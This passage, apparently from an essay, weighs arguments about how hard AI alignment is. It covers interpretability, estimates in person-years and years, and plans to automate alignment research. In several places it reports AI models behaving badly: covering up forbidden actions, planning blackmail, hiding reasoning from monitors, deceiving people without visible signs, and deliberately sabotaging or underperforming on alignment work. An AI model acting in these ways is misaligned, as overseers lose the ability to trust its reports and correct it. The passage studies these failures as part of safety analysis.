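Three months later Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replied to sceptics in general. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. This seems too quick, because people designed the training procedure but not what a trained network does with its billions of numbers. His examples of practical benefits are more persuasive. Studying the internal workings of models led to better image classifiers, better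 designs for language models and better ways of representing the position of each word, which helped today's models take in very long texts.

In 2024, The Compendium argued that companies could use mechanistic interpretability to race faster, and one reader found it unclear how. Potts's list shows how, since nearly everything on it made models more capable.

Potts concedes that he has no success story on safety. In his example, an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, informal analysis revealed the causes, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, mechanistic analysis didn't warn of the problem or help fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests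 begin to fail.

Both of the best-known company teams have since moved away from full reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team did so during 2025 and now tries to solve specific problems and measure its progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year, and Lindsey's reasons for it are close to Potts's prediction about tests. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative to a monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Finding out why often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time, so Anthropic now uses interpretability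 to investigate these incidents.

That gives interpretability a use in safety that Potts could not point to in 2025, though only for investigating after something has gone wrong. It also somewhat weakens the company analogy, because brain scans might well help establish whether a company's chief accountant is lying, even though they don't explain how the company works. The analogy still holds for failures that no single part reveals. One reader connected it with "deep deceptiveness", the idea that an AI could deceive people without any internal process that looks like deception. A monitor that searched for the usual signs of lying would find nothing in such a case, however well it worked, and none of these results rules out this kind of deception.

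### Whether present methods could be enough

Some researchers have become less worried after seeing this record. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have progressed smoothly, so no new one will suddenly overpower everyone else. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Current models are better aligned than he expected, and he is hopeful about using weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger ones. Ryan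 Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, also says that basic methods of this kind have worked better than he expected, which counts against The Compendium's dismissal of scalable oversight.

Anthropic's work on blackmail is a good example of the learning that Garriga-Alonso describes. Researchers found a failure, worked out a likely cause and developed training that helped well beyond the original case. They could do this because the model wrote its blackmail plans in plain English. In Google's accidental experiment, however, the model increasingly kept quiet, and if that becomes common, developers will have fewer failures to learn from. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says researchers are still working in "easy mode" because models aren't yet superhuman, and Greenblatt expects many methods to stop working once they are.

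Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk that people accept from nuclear reactors. Russell is asking what standard a dangerous technology should meet, whereas the optimists are mostly saying that alignment has gone better than they feared. A millionfold reduction in Dalrymple's lower figure of 5% would leave a chance of one in 20 million, so someone could agree with Dalrymple's estimate and still think that present methods fall far short of Russell's standard.

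Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, comes closer to the real disagreement, which is about how hard the alignment problems are. He thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe the problems are hard but solvable with its approaches, while people who believe they are much harder than that see a grim outlook for everyone.

Current models' good record is weak evidence on this point, because it has more than one explanation. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. Kutasov and colleagues likewise say that models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic. Limited abilities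 will provide less protection as models improve. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

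## Estimates of the money, people and time needed

The Compendium gives only loose estimates of what alignment would require. "Billions or trillions of dollars" spans a factor of a thousand, and Leahy and colleagues don't say how many years the money would cover or what it would buy. They estimate that an AI would pass every human scientific frontier in weeks or months, but they start from an AI "about as smart as humanity". That is far beyond an AI that matches one good researcher, and getting from one to the other could take a long or a short time. Other people have given more specific numbers, which are also rough but can be used in calculations.

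### A scale from trivial to impossible

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a chart of how hard people think alignment is, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. *How hard a problem is alignment*, published in March 2026, tries to measure the middle three in person-years, using historical estimates from Claude Opus 4.5. For steam engines it counts only safety work, such as valves, boiler inspection and the physics behind them. For Apollo it counts all the rocketry that led up to it, except the separate Soviet programme.

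| Problem | Estimated work, in person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, up to March 2026 | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment, up to March 2026 | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

P versus NP is the computer science question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It comes after Apollo on Olah's scale, even though mathematicians had spent less than a five-hundredth of Apollo's labour on it. Up to Apollo, the scale roughly measures how much work a problem takes, and a government that wants to reach the Moon can hire 400,000 people to do that work. Beyond Apollo, it measures how far a problem depends on one person's insight, which a government can't get by hiring more people.

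The range for alignment is wide because the AI models used to produce it gave different estimates. After searching the web, ChatGPT gave estimates as high as 26,000 person-years, while Claude's highest was about 12,000. The author couldn't find a clear reason for the difference and briefly wondered whether one of the models was deliberately doing poor work on a safety question. He kept the lowest and highest figures and used 10,000 as a middle value.

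He guessed how much of the job is complete by asking what the older fields had achieved after the same amount of work. Steam-engine safety passed 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and most of thermodynamics but still had at least three quarters of the detailed work ahead of them. Rocketry passed the same point around 1945, when the best rocket in the world flew 200 miles and exploded. He thinks AI safety is somewhere between the two. His gut feeling is that it is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding routine work that AI could soon take over.

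If a field is 10–20% done after 10,000 person-years, it needs 50,000 to 100,000 in total. At $500,000 per person-year, including computing, the whole job would cost $25–50 billion. At the same rate, a problem the size of steam-engine safety would cost about $7–15 billion, and one that took as much labour as Apollo would cost about $1.7 trillion. Apollo itself cost roughly $200 billion in today's money because its average worker cost much less. "Billions or trillions" covers the whole range from the steam engine to Apollo, so it can't help anyone choose between them, which is where most of the disagreement lies. Governments and technology companies could afford most of that range. Apollo's $200 billion was about 40% of OpenAI's valuation when the post appeared.

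AI development could end in disaster even if alignment is an easy problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and posts as evhub, thinks developers can succeed if they only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. Dickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, disagrees. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, which earlier steam devices had not needed, and he allegedly crashed it into a wall. Cugnot's successors could learn from the crash. Dickens argues that methods that worked on the previous model might fail on a superintelligent one, and that nobody would get the chance to make the small changes needed to fix them. A company might also know how to align its model but skip the work because a competitor was close behind.

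His argument assumes that a new model is enough of an advance over the old one to evade tests that caught the old one. If developers advance in smaller steps, they have more chances to notice missing safeguards. In either case, a total in person-years doesn't show whether people will do the work before it is needed.

### From person-years to calendar years

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found the equivalent of about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated 300 and 100.

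McAleese's count is probably low. He guessed the number of people at each organisation from its staff page, LinkedIn and publications. He put 30 at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought there were more than 40. Another reader noticed that his new data had also raised the figures for earlier years, which suggested that he tends to find people late. That reader thought the true current number might be 50–100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. Many more may work outside the organisations he tracks. In one database of frontier AI safety papers, only 150 of the 954 from 2026 were backed by a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

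McAleese compares the field with the Human Genome Project, which had around 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had around 2,000. He concludes that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. Those projects had the advantage that everyone involved knew what a complete genome or a working vaccine would look like, whereas there is no agreed test for a finished solution to alignment.

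His best fit for the growth of technical staff is 21% a year. If all the work done so far grows by a fraction g each year, and a share s of the job is complete today, the job reaches 100% after t years, where s × (1 + g)^t = 1. Solving for t gives

t = ln(1/s) / ln(1 + g).

| Yearly growth in total work done | Years left if 10% is done | Years left if 20% is done |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 12.1 | 8.4 |
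| 25% | 10.3 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 4.0 |

The bottom row is too optimistic for a field that has been growing at 21% a year. After steady growth at that rate, past work equals a little over five years of current output. If staff began growing by 50% a year now, total work would at first grow more slowly than staff. Finishing the job would then take about seven and a half years if 10% is already done, or five and a half if 20% is. *How hard a problem is alignment* makes a similar correction, in which five years of 50% growth would multiply staff by more than seven but total work by only about four.

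Faster growth looks possible. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, received 460 applications for summer 2023 and more than 1,220 for summer 2024. According to the post, a lack of money limits the field more than a lack of candidates, and the field's growth rate should more than double. But one of McAleese's readers estimated that the number of people making AI more capable is growing by 30–40% a year, so alignment has been falling further behind in staff.

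The estimate depends even more on the guess about how much of the work is already done. Transformer reports that some researchers now think alignment is mostly solved. At a growth rate of 21% a year, the work would take another 14 months if 80% is complete or 24 years if 1% is complete, and no measurement rules out either percentage.

### Whether researchers add up

These calculations treat every person-year as an equal contribution to the same job. One objection is that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack". On this view, four times as many skilled people wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time, because each person capable of leading the research sets off in a new direction. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early leaders of the field, have research programmes that contribute little to each other. Assistants might make one leader twice as fast, but a new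 leader hardly helps the existing ones.

For example, suppose every research path would succeed after 20 to 40 years, with all times in that range equally likely. One researcher would take 30 years on average. With four researchers on separate paths, the first to succeed would take an average of 24 years, and with nine, 22. No matter how many joined, none could finish in less than 20. If four researchers could divide one 30-year path equally between them, they would need only seven and a half years.

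The history of the steam engine includes both kinds of work. Boiler inspection took an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, and twice as many inspectors could check about twice as many boilers. But hiring more inspectors in 1830 would not have produced the second law of thermodynamics any sooner. Thermodynamics took only an estimated 500 to 1,200 person-years, spread over six decades because people such as Clausius and Kelvin had to build on earlier results.

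Much current alignment research resembles inspection. Researchers can test many sets of training examples at once, look for failures in many models and compare results. *How hard a problem is alignment* expects most of the remaining work to be similar, as in air or nuclear safety, where engineers add precautions until the risk is low enough. The stacking argument seems much stronger for the breakthroughs that The Compendium says are necessary. If even one of them is necessary and takes a few people 20 years of thought, the table's figures are too low, and no budget would shorten that time.

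### Having AI do the research

AI might make up for the shortage of people and time by doing the alignment research itself. OpenAI adopted this plan in 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* The team later collapsed, but the idea survived. Situational Awareness' *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter in a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, expects developers to solve part of the problem through easy experimental gains and the rest with "millions of automated AI researchers". *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, however, argues that an "AI scientist" will not solve the problem.

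The Compendium compares the people who would check the AI's results to "a group of preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins", and says they might need years to review a single breakthrough. One early reader replied that the difference in ability was unlikely to appear all at once. He expected something more like smart scientists reviewing somewhat smarter ones, with the smarter ones having to show all their unfinished thinking and being tested in a huge range of extreme situations.

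How much this matters depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. Suppose 90,000 person-years of research remain, AI does all of it almost instantly, and 1,000 people check the results. If checking takes 1% as long as the research would have taken people, they finish in about 11 months, and at 10% they need nine years. The Compendium's analogy implies a very high percentage, while its critic expects a low one, at least for the first few generations of AI researchers.

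In mathematics the percentage can be tiny. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with an argument that few people can follow. If AI agents write out such an argument in a formal language, a small, well-tested program can check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People then need to trust only that program and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, even if they don't understand the proof.

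So people can sometimes check the work of an AI far more capable than they are. The method works because the theorem fits on one line. Nobody can yet write a formal statement that means "this AI will not try to take power from people", and a proof of the wrong statement would be useless. AI could still prove narrower things, for instance that the software confining a model has no flaw of a certain kind.

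*Can we safely automate alignment research* bases a plan on this difference. Developers would first automate a huge amount of research that they can check by experiment or formal proof, then use the results to help automate the conceptual research that they can't check in either way. This is the most promising version of the shortcut, because people don't have to trust AI with the hardest questions first. But it only works if experiments on today's models can stand in for experiments on a superintelligence, which Dickens doubts. He adds that the more work people hand over, the harder it is for them to tell whether the plan is succeeding.

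An AI used for alignment research also has to try to do it well. *How hard a problem is alignment* reports that researchers have caught misaligned models sabotaging code and deliberately doing poor work on tasks meant to help with alignment. It compares relying on imperfectly aligned AI for this research to asking an animal that may be partly a fox to design a henhouse.

If a model got half as much done on safety research as on other work only because it was slower, developers could run twice as many copies and get the same output. But if it quietly gave up on methods that work, it would produce false negative results, and researchers who trusted them might drop good ideas. Running more copies would produce more of these false results.

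The sabotage came from models with an extreme tendency to reward hack. Anthropic produced one by deliberately doing reinforcement learning badly, and the model would lie and sabotage code when its opportunities to cheat were at risk. The post's author thinks a careless company could create such a model by mistake. He still wants AI to help with alignment, but with humans supervising it more closely than in any other kind of research.

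A commenter on *can we safely automate alignment research* argued that even with a willing AI, capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. Researchers who make AI more capable can recover from a failure and try again, while a failure of alignment could be permanent. If capabilities research is easier to automate, the AI that was supposed to save time on alignment would also reduce the time available to solve it.

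### The time available

That deadline may be very near. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. *How hard a problem is alignment* assumes that people have 5 to 20 years. It expresses the hope that AGI is at least five years away, and says superintelligence could follow quickly or slowly.

To finish alignment within a year, the field would have to bring its total work to five times what it has done so far if it is 20% done, or ten times if it is 10% done, which hiring can't achieve. Five years would probably not be enough either. If the field grows 21% a year, by then it would have completed about a quarter of the job if it is 10% done today, or half if it is 20% done, and by the table's figures it would finish three to seven years too late. The Compendium's suspicion about time therefore looks well founded for anyone who accepts the 10–20%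 guess and expects superintelligence within about five years. With 20 years, the field would finish early in every row of the table, provided that researchers' contributions do add up.

Developers could also gain time by waiting. A company that waited alone would gain little if its competitors carried on, so every leading developer would have to agree to a delay of several years, which is why The Compendium turns to governments. Someone who thinks that 80% of the work is already done could ask for a much shorter delay. On that view, the field would need only about two extra months even if superintelligence were a year away.
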